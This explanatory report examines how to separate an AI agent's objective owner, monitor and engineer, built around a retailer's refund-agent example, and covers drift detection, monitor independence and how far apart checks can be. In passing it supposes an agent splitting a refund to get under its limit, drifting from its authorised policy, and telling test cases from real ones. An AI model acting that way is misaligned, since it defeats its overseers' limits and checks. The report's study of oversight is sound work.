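# Who sets an AI system's objectives, who monitors it and who builds it: separating the three roles

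## What are the three roles, and where does the idea of separating them come from?

An organisation that lets an AI system act on its own needs someone to decide what the system is for, someone to watch what it does, and someone to build it. Separating the roles means giving these jobs to different people. Whether to separate them matters most for agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. No single author came up with the three-way division. It draws on accounting, computer security, safety engineering and recent work on AI oversight, which do not all divide the work in the same way.

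### A refund agent

An online retailer might let an AI agent handle refunds. When a customer reports a cracked kettle, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, perhaps asks for a photograph, and then returns the money, offers store credit or refuses. It can refund up to $200 by itself and passes larger refunds to an employee. It deals with several hundred messages a day, and employees don't read most of them.

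Somebody has to decide what this agent is for in more detail than "handle refunds". The retailer wants to keep its customers, keep its money and catch people who claim refunds for kettles that arrived intact. Those aims conflict in ordinary cases, such as when a customer has no photograph. The objective owner is the person or body with authority to decide and revise what the system is for, whose preferences it serves and what it must not do. These decisions go into a specification, the written statement of the system's objectives and limits, against which other people can judge its conduct. For this agent, the specification should include the $200 limit and a rule for customers who have no photograph.

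The monitor is the person or body that watches the system's conduct and can halt it. At the retailer, this means reading a sample of conversations and following the daily total of refunds. Software can serve as a monitoring tool, for instance by raising an alarm when refunds double overnight, but the monitor is the person who responds to the alarm. That person needs halt authority, which is the recognised power and technical means to stop a system without first getting the consent of those who want it to run. Here, the monitor might have a switch that cuts the agent off from the payment system, and could use it on a Saturday night even if the head of sales objected.

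The engineer is the person or team that builds, configures, updates and repairs the system. For the refund agent, the engineer writes its instructions, connects it to the order records and swaps in a new version of the underlying AI model when one comes out. Few retailers train that model themselves. EU law calls the organisation that develops an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, and the engineer's work is often split between the two.

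The monitor looks for two kinds of trouble. A boundary violation is a single action outside the limits set for the system, such as the agent paying out $350 without asking anyone. Value drift is a gradual departure of the system's conduct from its authorised purposes and priorities. It is harder to see because it can happen even if no single action breaks a rule. Suppose the specification allows both cash and store credit, and the agent offers credit to one customer in ten in January but is steering six in ten towards it by June. Each offer was allowed, but nobody at the retailer chose the refund policy that resulted.

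A role here is a set of decisions and powers, not a job title. A "head of AI" may hold all three roles and a committee may hold one, so a title does not settle who makes a particular decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, argues that oversight does not arise incidentally, so an organisation has to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure.

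Being responsible for a task is also different from answering for its result. If the retailer pays a student to read fifty conversations a week, the student is responsible for the reading. The manager who arranged this answers for whether it catches anything, and cannot pass that duty on to the student, let alone to the agent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, notes that under present governance rules a named person or organisation is responsible for an AI system's risks, never the system itself. Ghanem grants that laws could assign this responsibility differently. As things stand, whoever answers for a system needs real authority over it, and the information, competence and time to use that authority.

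### Scribes, bookkeepers and two-key locks

Accountants were separating roles long before computers existed. Stone, writing on the early history of auditing, describes the treasury of ancient Egypt, where one scribe recorded the goods that came to the warehouse and another stood on the roof and checked the containers as they went into the store. A dishonest scribe would have needed the other's help. Jones (2008), in *Internal control, accountability and corporate governance*, compared modern controls with those of medieval England, including the twelfth-century royal exchequer, and found that most modern controls were already in use then.

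The idea is now called separation (or segregation) of duties, the rule that no one person controls every step of a task in which error or abuse would do serious harm. The Association of Corporate Treasurers suggests testing for it by asking whether any one employee could make a mistake, or steal, and then also hide it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit body, sets out the rule for government managers in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Managers should consider separating authority, custody and accounting. In a payments office, one employee approves the payment, another has charge of the money and a third keeps the books. For computer systems, GAO adds that no individual should control all the critical stages of a process or be able to override the automated ones.

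GAO acknowledges that two employees who collude can defeat this arrangement, and that some offices have too few people for it. Managers in those offices must design another safeguard, which auditors call a compensating control. A common one is later review by an outsider.

The accountants' three duties correspond loosely to the three roles around an agent. Authority resembles the objective owner's job, accounting resembles the monitor's, and custody resembles the engineer's, since the engineer works directly on the agent. The monitor's job differs from the bookkeeper's in one important way. A bookkeeper who finds a discrepancy can report it in the morning, because money in a safe does nothing by itself. The refund agent keeps paying people all night, so its monitor may need to stop it.

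Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computer security in 1975, when they included "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for protecting information in computers. They reasoned that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and one person's mistake or betrayal is then not enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

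David Clark and David Wilson brought the bookkeeper's version into software in 1987. The military, whose main concern was secrecy, had strongly influenced computer security at the time. Clark and Wilson argued that a business cares more about integrity, meaning that its records are correct and nobody has altered them improperly. In their model, employees can change the accounts only by running approved procedures, each of which leaves the books in a consistent state. The computer enforces a list of who may run which procedure on which data. Another rule, which bears directly on the engineer's role, is that a person who can certify a procedure may not run it, because they could otherwise approve a crooked procedure and then use it.

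### How independent is a second pair of eyes?

All of these rules protect mainly against a person who errs or cheats and then covers it up. But the refund agent's engineer may check its work honestly and still miss a fault, because the engineer still holds the assumption that caused it. A second person helps only if they would not make the same assumption. Their usefulness therefore depends on independence, the degree to which a checker's judgement and mistakes are unconnected with those of the person or system being checked.

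Software engineers have been trying to pin this down for decades. Their reference point is IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers on the verification and validation of software. Verification asks whether the software matches its specification, and validation asks whether it does what its users need. In an annex to the edition that IEEE (2005) published, independence has three parts:

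- Technical independence: the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or test the ones they share with the developers.
- Managerial independence: the checkers belong to a separate organisation, choose for themselves what to examine and how, and report their findings without the developers' prior approval.
- Financial independence: someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so that nobody can end an awkward inquiry by moving the money elsewhere.

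The annex defines independence but does not require every project to have it. IEEE describes five common arrangements. In the "classical" one, a separate organisation does the checking and has all three kinds of independence in full. At the other extreme, in the "embedded" one, the checkers are the developer's own staff, attend the same meetings and have hardly any independence of any kind. Regulations generally require the classical form where a failure could kill people. The standard is still in use, and its current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

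Real organisations tend to fall somewhere between these poles. In the early 1990s a committee examined how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of its report from the National Academies Press, describes the safety and quality office at the Johnson Space Center. The office was independent in management because it answered to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme paid for part of this work. The committee also heard from the US Air Force that the further the checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive.

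Ghanem argues that AI has opened a hole in the IEEE definition. Two companies can be separate in staff, management and money and still license the same AI model, or use models that learned from the same public data. They would satisfy the standard and share the same blind spots. Some arithmetic shows how much that can matter. Say that a builder leaves a flaw in 10 cases out of 100, and that a checker would overlook a flaw in 20 cases out of 100. If the two sets of cases are unconnected, about 2 flaws in 100 cases get past both. If the checker's 20 bad cases include all of the builder's 10, then all 10 get past, although neither party has become any worse at the job. In Ghanem's formula the gap between those results is a covariance, a measure of how far the two parties find the same cases hard:

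escape rate = (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate) + covariance

A reviewer's independence therefore depends on whose work is under review. The same reviewer may be independent of one builder and not of another, and a human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is already less independent. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured the effect across building, defending and testing together. Existing measurements, of pairs of AI-written programs and of models that judge other models, suggest that it occurs. At the least, a retailer that buys its refund agent and its monitoring tool from different companies cannot assume that the two will make different mistakes.

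### Other ways to cut the roles

Recent writers on AI oversight agree that "the human in the loop" lumps together several jobs, but they disagree about which ones. Internal auditors have their own way of dividing roles, the Three Lines Model, and two schemes from 2026 are specific to AI.

| Scheme | Role | What it involves | Nearest of the three roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanem | Operator | Approves or performs single actions | None |
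| Ghanem | Supervisor | Adjusts the bounds on the system within policy, watches it, vetoes and halts | Monitor, with some of the objective owner's work |
| Ghanem | Accountable owner | Owns the specification, accepts the remaining risk, answers for outcomes | Objective owner, with the last-resort halt |
| Gaube and colleagues | Real-time oversight | Corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm | Monitor |
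| Gaube and colleagues | Systemic oversight | Looks for patterns over many cases, then retrains or redesigns | Monitor and engineer together |
| Gaube and colleagues | Compliance oversight | Enforces legal and contractual duties | Monitor |

Ghanem's scheme is based on which actions a machine may take alone. The operator handles actions that the machine may not take alone, like the employee who decides on refunds above $200. The engineer is not one of the roles, and appears only as a member of the team from which the accountable owner must be independent. The supervisor both adjusts the limits and checks that the system keeps to them, two jobs that the three-role scheme would divide. Ghanem is inconsistent about the first job, since the rules for assigning levels of autonomy have the accountable owner draw the limits. The accountable owner also combines authority over the specification with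 the last-resort power to halt. This is a little uncomfortable because the owner of a system's purpose is often the person who most wants it to run, and halt authority is supposed to work without that person's consent. The supervisor can also halt the system, so the owner's power to halt is a backstop, but in a small organisation the supervisor may well report to the owner.

Gaube and colleagues sort oversight mainly by its timescale and aim, with hospitals as a running example. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient does real-time oversight. A system designer who notices over many cases that the model's performance is slipping, and retrains it, does systemic oversight. A compliance officer who reads patient reports and orders retraining does compliance oversight. Their systemic layer combines the monitor and the engineer, so the designer who looks for a fault may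 also have caused it. They do not treat this combination as necessary, since in another of their examples clinical safety officers watch the model for drift. The larger difference is that nobody in their three layers decides what the system is for. The goals come with the task, and the overseers manage the risks. That is often reasonable in a hospital, where few people dispute the purpose of finding a haemorrhage on a scan, but the refund agent's purpose is much more open to dispute.

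Compared with these two, the three-role scheme has the weakness of using one word, monitor, for both the radiologist who corrects one report and the officer who studies a month of statistics, although they need different skills and very different amounts of time. Its advantage is that it separates the three kinds of power that are most dangerous in combination, because nobody is left to contradict a person who can set the purpose, change the machine and judge the results.

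### Four ways to fail

Even when all three roles have been named, one may go unfilled. If nobody at the retailer decides what to do about customers without photographs, the agent will still treat them somehow, and the retailer's policy will be whatever the engineer's instructions happen to produce.

Roles may also merge, often without anyone deciding that they should. The developer who built the refund agent is the only person who can read its logs, so the developer becomes its monitor as well. The bookkeepers had this case in mind, and anyone can spot it by listing who holds each role.

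A role whose holder has no power is harder to spot. The retailer may have appointed a monitor who reads the conversations faithfully, sees in March that something is wrong, and can only email the sales department. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious danger of badly designed oversight because it creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Ghanem would not count such a person at all, and writes that an operator who lacks the competence, information or time for the decision "is not oversight".

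Lastly, the holder may have the power but depend on the person whose work they check. The retailer's monitor has a working switch, but the head of sales, who set the agent's objectives, also writes the monitor's annual review and pays for the monitor's hours. NASA's safety office had a mild form of this problem. A monitoring tool can also depend on what it checks, in the sense that Ghanem describes. If it runs on the same model as the refund agent, it is likely to miss the refunds that the agent gets wrong.

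## What does the objective owner decide, and what happens when nobody decides it?

The objective owner starts with a purpose, such as "handle refunds", and has to make it specific enough for an agent to follow and a monitor to check. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, illustrates how much a purpose alone leaves open with the example of an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction makes clear what counts as success, but not which ways of making money are off limits, when the agent must ask for consent, whether it may hand work to other agents, or who is liable if it harms somebody.

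A human employee would fill many of these gaps from custom, common sense and fear of dismissal. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. If he is right, the objective owner has to decide more in advance than a manager would for a new employee.

### From a purpose to a specification

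For the refund agent there are six things to decide, and at each of them something the retailer cares about can drop out.

The first decision is whom the agent serves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, separate the beneficiaries, whose interests a system should serve, from the principal, who has the authority to set and revise its goal, possibly on the beneficiaries' behalf. Their principal is what this report calls the objective owner. The retailer is the principal here, but the beneficiaries presumably include its customers and the shoppers who end up paying for other people's fraud. If the specification mentions only the retailer, it doesn't account for the honest customer who gives up after a second request for a photograph.

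The objective owner next decides what counts as success. The retailer wants customers to come back, but finding out whether they do would take a year, so somebody picks a number that is available by Friday, such as the share of messages resolved without a complaint. Li and colleagues point out that a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are different targets. A customer who accepts store credit because she didn't know she could have cash has expressed a preference, and the agent has satisfied it. Her case counts as a success under the retailer's measure, even though cash would have served her interests better.

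The owner also has to decide which aim takes priority when two conflict. A specification that tells the agent to keep customers, save money and catch fraud, without ranking them, leaves the ranking to the agent. Experienced staff have a ranking, but often they can't state it and only show it in how they handle particular cases. Worked examples help them write it down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company uses such examples in its Model Spec, a public document on how its AI models should behave. Each example usually pairs a good response with a bad one, often on a hard request near the point where the right answer changes. Good examples are hard to write. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the October 2026 revision, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so neither a reader nor a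 model learns what to do in a hard case. A retailer would make the same mistake if its example were a claim for a cracked kettle with a clear photograph. A more useful example would be a claim from a customer of ten years who has no photograph and has already claimed twice this year.

Fourth, the objective owner decides what to prohibit. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which no business or user can override, from defaults, which hold until somebody asks for something else. Either kind can fail to produce what the owner wants. A persistent customer may talk the agent out of asking for a photograph if that is only a default, but if it is a hard rule, the agent will refuse a blind customer who cannot take one. An agent can also follow the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, for example by paying a $350 refund in two parts, each under the $200 limit. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's revised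 text tells models not to get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

The fifth decision is which actions need approval. The $200 limit covers only monetary harm. Closing a customer's account on suspicion of fraud costs the retailer nothing that day, but it may hurt the customer far more than a refused refund. OpenAI's guidance on side effects is a better model here because its criteria are whether an action is reversible, whether it is proportionate to the goal and whether it would come as a bad surprise.

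Finally, somebody must have the right to change the specification. This is easy to overlook when the specification is new, because it seems obvious who that person is. Six months later, an engineer might shorten the instructions to suit a new model and drop the line about long-standing customers without anyone having decided to remove it.

A capable model can work out only some of this for itself. OpenAI writes that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success has an objective test, as in mathematics. But it argues that being "helpful and safe" involves value judgements on which people differ, and that if this were the only rule, people would have nothing specific to debate and would be leaving the decisions to the model. In the refund case, a more capable agent will predict better which customers will come back, but it can't learn from the order records how much the retailer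 ought to care about an honest customer who won't.

### Setting goals and resetting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether people can still decide what they want and get it, whereas most writing about losing control of AI focuses on whether people can still constrain the machine. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and someone who hopes to win the lottery isn't in control, because they can't win reliably.

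They separate the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to reach them. An entity can be a person, a company or something as loose as a research field. In their notation, f(g, s) is "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a goal g if it has some system s for which f(g, s) is "yes". Being in control of one goal does not put an entity in control of another, even when the first is a step towards the second. The retailer may be fully in control of "answer every message within an hour" but have no control over "keep honest customers", the goal that the fast answers were supposed to serve.

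Since some goals will fail, an entity must also be able to reset them. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport and can take another road, book a later flight or, if the weather at the destination is dangerous, call off the trip. Each change gives up a smaller goal to save a larger one. A tourist who insists on the original road loses the whole holiday. Similarly, a retailer whose courier starts smashing parcels in December may have to drop its photograph rule for a month to keep its customers, and somebody must be able to make that change when the problem occurs.

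Chin and colleagues list three ways to lose the power to set goals:

- **Complete loss.** The entity no longer exists or cannot act, like a government that is unable to convene. At the retailer, the manager who wrote the specification has left and has no successor.
- **Partial loss.** The entity keeps setting goals it cannot reach, its judgement is impaired, or it is stuck in one area. A committee might agree on everything about refunds except what to do without a photograph.
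- **Inability to change goals.** The entity clings to a goal that has stopped serving its purpose. Chin and colleagues also put the opposite trouble here, which they call goal shift, where an entity gradually replaces good goals with worse ones.

These categories are not very good for diagnosis. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that a failure to change a goal can count equally well as a failure of decision-making or as a misalignment between a lower goal and a higher one. They also let whoever sets a goal judge what is "plausible" and "reliable", which makes the standard too lenient for a complacent owner. The framework is more useful for showing that a company can have lost control even when its agent follows every instruction, because nobody there is able to choose the instructions.

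The objective owner can keep that power without deciding everything. In another of their examples, a delivery company sets its drivers' routes and schedules and leaves the driving to them. An organisation that exerts too much control at the lower level can even lose control at the higher one, as when a manager restricts skilled staff so tightly that they can't find the best solution to a problem.

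### Why competence is not enough

Li and colleagues distinguish clarifying a goal from revising it. An engineer who asks what the retailer meant by "damaged" is clarifying the goal by getting information, which anyone competent can do. Deciding that the retailer will from now on prefer store credit to cash revises the goal, and that requires standing, which an institution confers under its own rules. The engineer, or the agent itself, may understand refunds better than the head of sales does, and it may seem wasteful to stop them from improving the policy, but their expertise does not give them the standing to revise it.

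Their definition of drift helps to show why. They write it as a distance:

drift = d(Ĝ, G)

G is the standard the principal has set, and Ĝ is the goal the system is actually pursuing. Drift is zero when the two match. If anyone with good judgement could change G, they could set it to match Ĝ, and drift would fall to zero even though the system's behaviour hadn't changed. When the principal revises G, the change is legitimate, and people then measure drift from the new standard.

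The refund agent's shift from cash towards store credit between January and June is value drift if nobody with the authority to choose it did so. If the objective owner ordered it in March, it is a policy, possibly a bad one. The figures would be the same either way, so a monitor can only tell which it is with a record of who changed the specification and when. Detecting drift has other limits too.

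Li and colleagues prove several theorems about detecting drift and spacing checks, but they describe the question of who may revise a goal as normative, so the claim about standing has to rest on other grounds. They also consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, an assumption that already contains part of the conclusion that people must keep authority over those purposes. They do not say that whoever has standing will choose well. They place the legitimacy of the principal's standard outside their framework and leave society to judge it.

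The company is worse off if the head of sales insists on a policy that is worse than the agent's. Li and colleagues would reduce this loss by having AI analyse and advise while the principal decides. In their example, a coding agent updates a company's software service. Once the agent has authenticated information on which service it is changing, it can run its tests and checks automatically, but a release that would change what the service is supposed to do goes to the principal. For refunds, the agent could report every month that a looser photograph rule would probably have kept more customers, and the objective owner could accept or refuse the change.

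Li and colleagues leave open whether an authorised revision still takes effect once a system is running. An owner who signs a new refund policy should therefore have someone check the next day that the agent is following it.

### Whose instructions win

The retailer sets objectives for its agent, but the company that trained the underlying model has already given it some, and the customer adds more in every conversation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganised the company's guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. A "developer" here is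 a business that builds on OpenAI's model, so the retailer is a developer and its customers are the users.

OpenAI resolves conflicts between the layers through what it calls the chain of command. Every policy in the Spec and every instruction has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. For an agent built on an OpenAI model, the order is roughly as follows.

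| Layer | Who decides | Who can override it | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | OpenAI | Neither developers nor users | No help with serious crimes |
| Developer's instructions | The retailer | OpenAI's hard rules prevail over them, but customers cannot change them | The $200 limit |
| User's instructions | The customer | OpenAI's hard rules and the retailer's instructions prevail over them | "Please answer in Spanish" |
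| Stronger defaults, such as truthfulness | OpenAI | Developers and users, but only explicitly | An accurate account of the refund policy |
| Weak defaults, such as tone | OpenAI | Developers and users, even by implication | A chatty reply to a chatty customer |

Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in October. But OpenAI did move the principle about controlling side effects from the highest level of authority down to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets this, although the answer he got from an AI model was that the move made no functional difference, given what users could already do. The change matters to a business like the retailer because the refund agent's users are people who want money from it. If the retailer has its own limits on side effects, it would do better to write them into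 its instructions than to rely on a default that its customers can waive.

The revised Spec also deals with the gap between what people ask for and what they want. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself. This is close to the distinction Li and colleagues draw. A good prediction of what the head of sales would say about missing photographs can inform the decision, but the head of sales still has to make it.

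A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions from different layers, but not between instructions from the same layer. If the head of sales wants generous refunds, the head of finance wants strict ones, and the retailer's instructions include both, the two have equal authority and the model has no ranking to apply. The retailer has to rank them, so it needs its own objective owner, however carefully OpenAI has written the Spec.

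Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version, so the objective owner is a group rather than one person. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it writes that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow the chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. Otherwise, OpenAI would be training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

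Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec, which he describes as a set of rules for action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the contrast. A retailer can usually look up a rule to see who decided a point and whether the retailer may decide otherwise, but it probably has to learn more from watching how a model behaves if that model relies more on character.

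### When nobody decides

An agent keeps running when its objective owner leaves. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper by an author at the company Wyrde AI, distinguishes an agent's "owner" from its "principal". The owner is whoever keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, under a mandate that the principal can revoke. The two can be different parties, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. The paper counts an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate for it, even if its goals originally came from somebody else.

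When the manager who wrote the refund specification resigned, the software didn't change, and the agent kept pursuing the goals she gave it. If nobody has taken over the mandate, an agent that worked for someone has become an autonomous one. This is true even though the mandate always belonged to the company on paper, because a company can revise or revoke a mandate only through a particular person or body, and the retailer no longer has one for this agent.

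Ferreira proposes, as a safeguard, that every agent should have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down and who is responsible for it when there is no principal. This would limit the damage, but an owner who can only switch the refund agent off cannot tell it how to treat people without photographs. Ferreira explains why a missing principal matters but presents no data, so the paper doesn't show how often one is missing.

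Sometimes the role looks filled because a vendor's defaults have taken the place of the owner's decisions. OpenAI describes a default as its best guess at what people want when they have not said. That guess may be sensible across all the businesses that use its models, but OpenAI did not make it with this retailer's refunds in mind and can change it. In October OpenAI cut back passages of the Spec about kindness, curiosity and love for humanity, as part of retiring what it called style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. A retailer that wanted a kind refund agent but never wrote that down was relying on OpenAI's document for it.

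Even if the Spec did not change, the retailer would inherit the model's actual behaviour, which may differ from the published default. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can lag behind the text and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

When nobody decides the objective, people can also start treating a measure as the objective. Chin and colleagues give the example of a research community whose goal shifts from publishing good research to publishing as much as possible, which they link to the difficulty of reproducing results in psychology. Nobody has to propose such a shift. At the retailer, a weekly chart might show the average cost of a refund. The engineer, who has no other instructions, adjusts the agent until the average falls, and the agent offers store credit more and more often. Measuring the cost is fine,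 but Chin and colleagues count such a shift as a failure when it threatens a higher goal. Someone must still hold the higher goal to notice the failure.

A company may still be legally responsible for its AI system when nobody has decided the system's objectives. Li and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger they could travel first and apply for a discount afterwards, although the airline's rules didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument. Li and colleagues conclude that an institution is responsible for any standard its system states, and must therefore specify who may set and revise those standards.

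The first half of that conclusion fits the ruling, though a tribunal in one Canadian province cannot settle the matter elsewhere. The second half is their advice, since the ruling is about who is responsible to the passenger and doesn't address whom an airline should put in charge of its chatbot. Air Canada had a policy on these fares, but its chatbot stated a different one. A retailer that has never decided what to do about missing photographs is in a weaker position, because it has no policy to cite against whatever its agent promised the customer.

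## How can a monitor tell that a system has crossed a boundary or drifted from its purpose?

A monitor can catch most boundary violations by comparing one action with one rule. If the refund agent pays out $350 without asking anyone, a few lines of ordinary software can compare the amount with the $200 limit and raise an alarm. When a violation spans several actions, such as a $350 refund paid in two parts, the software has to add up everything the agent has paid on the same order. In both cases, the check must cover every action. If a student reads only fifty of the 2,100 messages the agent handles in a week, the chance that a lone forbidden refund is among them is about one in forty.

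Drift is harder to detect, because the monitor has to compare many conversations with a goal, a plan, a policy or some other "explicit reference", as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter long agent tasks, calls it. If the objective owner was content with January, when 10% of customers got store credit, January can serve as the reference. With fifty conversations a week, the monitor would easily notice a rise to 60% but not a rise to 15%, which would mean seven or eight cases instead of five, because the count varies by that much in an ordinary week. After four weeks, the monitor would have about 30 cases in 200 instead of 20, which is harder to explain by chance.

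The agent goes on acting during those four weeks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Each reply matters little, but the replies together can do serious harm, and the pattern may become visible only afterwards. If the research leader approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of having an agent. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put more of their effort into what they specify beforehand, including the conditions under which the agent must hand a case over.

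### What a monitor can watch

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals, which succeeds only if the monitor has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. A retailer has roughly five sources of information, and each leaves something out.

| What the monitor watches | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | Single forbidden actions, sudden jumps in totals | Anything the log records wrongly or not at all |
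| Samples that people judge | Bad decisions within the rules, gradual change | Rare violations, and whatever the reader overlooks |
| Complaints | Harm that customers notice | Customers who don't know they could have had cash, and fraudsters, who are satisfied |
| Outcomes, such as repeat purchases | Whether the agent serves its purpose | Recent changes, since the figures arrive months late and have many other causes |
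| Repeated test cases | Changes in how the agent treats the same message | Situations that nobody thought to test |

A log can be wrong about simple things. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants were asked to have a web-browsing agent put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also wanted two side dishes. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two items.

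Steady inputs can also mislead a monitor. Li and colleagues point out that the right answer to a given kind of input can change while the inputs look the same. The retailer's chart of incoming messages might stay flat, with the same number of cracked-kettle photographs each month, even as a growing share of those photographs are fakes.

AI systems still need monitoring after launch, even if they were tested beforehand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and that most businesses can't afford to test long sequences thoroughly. NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after release crucial because AI systems vary and behave unpredictably.

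Test cases are still useful after launch, because the monitor can hold the message constant and see whether the answer changes. The retailer could send the agent the same hundred invented complaints every month. Baum and colleagues use a philosophical definition under which a system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently were the reason different. The retailer could therefore run a sharper test by sending pairs of messages that are identical except that one customer has shopped there for ten years. If the specification calls for leniency towards long-standing customers and the agent consistently treats both customers alike, it is not tracking that part of its purpose. The test loses its value if the agent can tell an invented customer from a real one.

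### When the agent's record cannot settle the question

Suppose the specification requires the agent to refund the customer's card. The agent selects "original payment method" and the payment system returns "success". In one run, the money goes to the card. In another, somebody has reconfigured the payment system so that the same command adds store credit to the customer's account. The agent reads the same message, issues the same command and receives the same reply in both runs, so the two records are identical even though only the second run departs from what the objective owner wanted.

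If two permitted runs leave the same record but only one has drifted, a monitor that relies on the record alone must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. This is Proposition 1 of Li and colleagues, who define the record as every input, state, output and log that the system can read. The result applies to a human reader, a simple rule and an AI model of any ability. A second monitor doesn't help if it reads the same record.

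For example, a bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a monitor can only check it by searching the literature. According to one audit, about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

The proof is short because it uses only the fact that a procedure given the same input twice cannot return two different answers. It is harder to show that such a pair of runs can occur, which Li and colleagues say must be established for each deployment. If the payment system returned an authenticated receipt naming the card, the two records would differ and this problem would disappear. The proposition also doesn't rule out monitors that are right most of the time. An alarm for unusual refund totals can be useful even though it can't certify that every run is free of drift.

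The monitor needs the owner's specification and facts from outside sources, which the agent's record may not contain. Without the specification, the monitor cannot tell whether store credit was the wrong result. The outside facts might come from the payment company's statement, a telephone call to the customer or the kettle itself. For each line of the specification, the monitor can ask how the record would differ if the agent broke that line. If the record would look the same, the monitor needs another source to check that line.

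Li and colleagues prove that no general procedure can correctly certify every possible system, once and before launch, for an unlimited future. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs. People can still certify restricted kinds of system, or check a fixed period by simulation, but somebody has to keep checking an agent that runs indefinitely in a changing business.

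### How far apart can the checks be?

Long tasks raise a question of timing, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Li and colleagues derive a rule for the longest stretch an agent should run between checks. Let p be the lowest probability that the agent gets a step right, given that all the earlier steps in the stretch were right. The probability that L steps in a row are all right is then at least p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the probability the organisation requires for an error-free stretch. The stretch must satisfy

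p^L ≥ τ

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

L × ln p ≥ ln τ

Since p is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality:

L ≤ ln τ / ln p

The longest permissible stretch, L*, is the largest whole number that satisfies this:

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

If an agent gets 95% of steps right (p = 0.95) and an organisation wants at least an even chance of an error-free stretch (τ = 0.5), then ln τ / ln p = −0.693 / −0.0513 = 13.5, so L* is 13 steps. If the agent gets 99% of steps right and the organisation wants at least a 90% chance, the result is −0.1054 / −0.01005 = 10.5, so L* is 10 steps.

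| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95 | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| p = 0.99 | 68 steps | 10 steps |

Cutting an agent's error rate to a fifth lets it run about five times as long between checks. The required reliability matters just as much, so a more accurate agent held to a strict standard can need checking more often than a less accurate agent held to a lax one.

The rule applies even when the steps aren't independent of each other. It assumes that each stretch starts from a correct state, that p holds in every situation the agent will meet, and that a step counts as correct only if it has no harmful irreversible effects. An organisation has to estimate p from its own deployment, and the result is sensitive to errors in that estimate. If the true value is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the chance of 13 error-free steps falls from 51% to about 25%.

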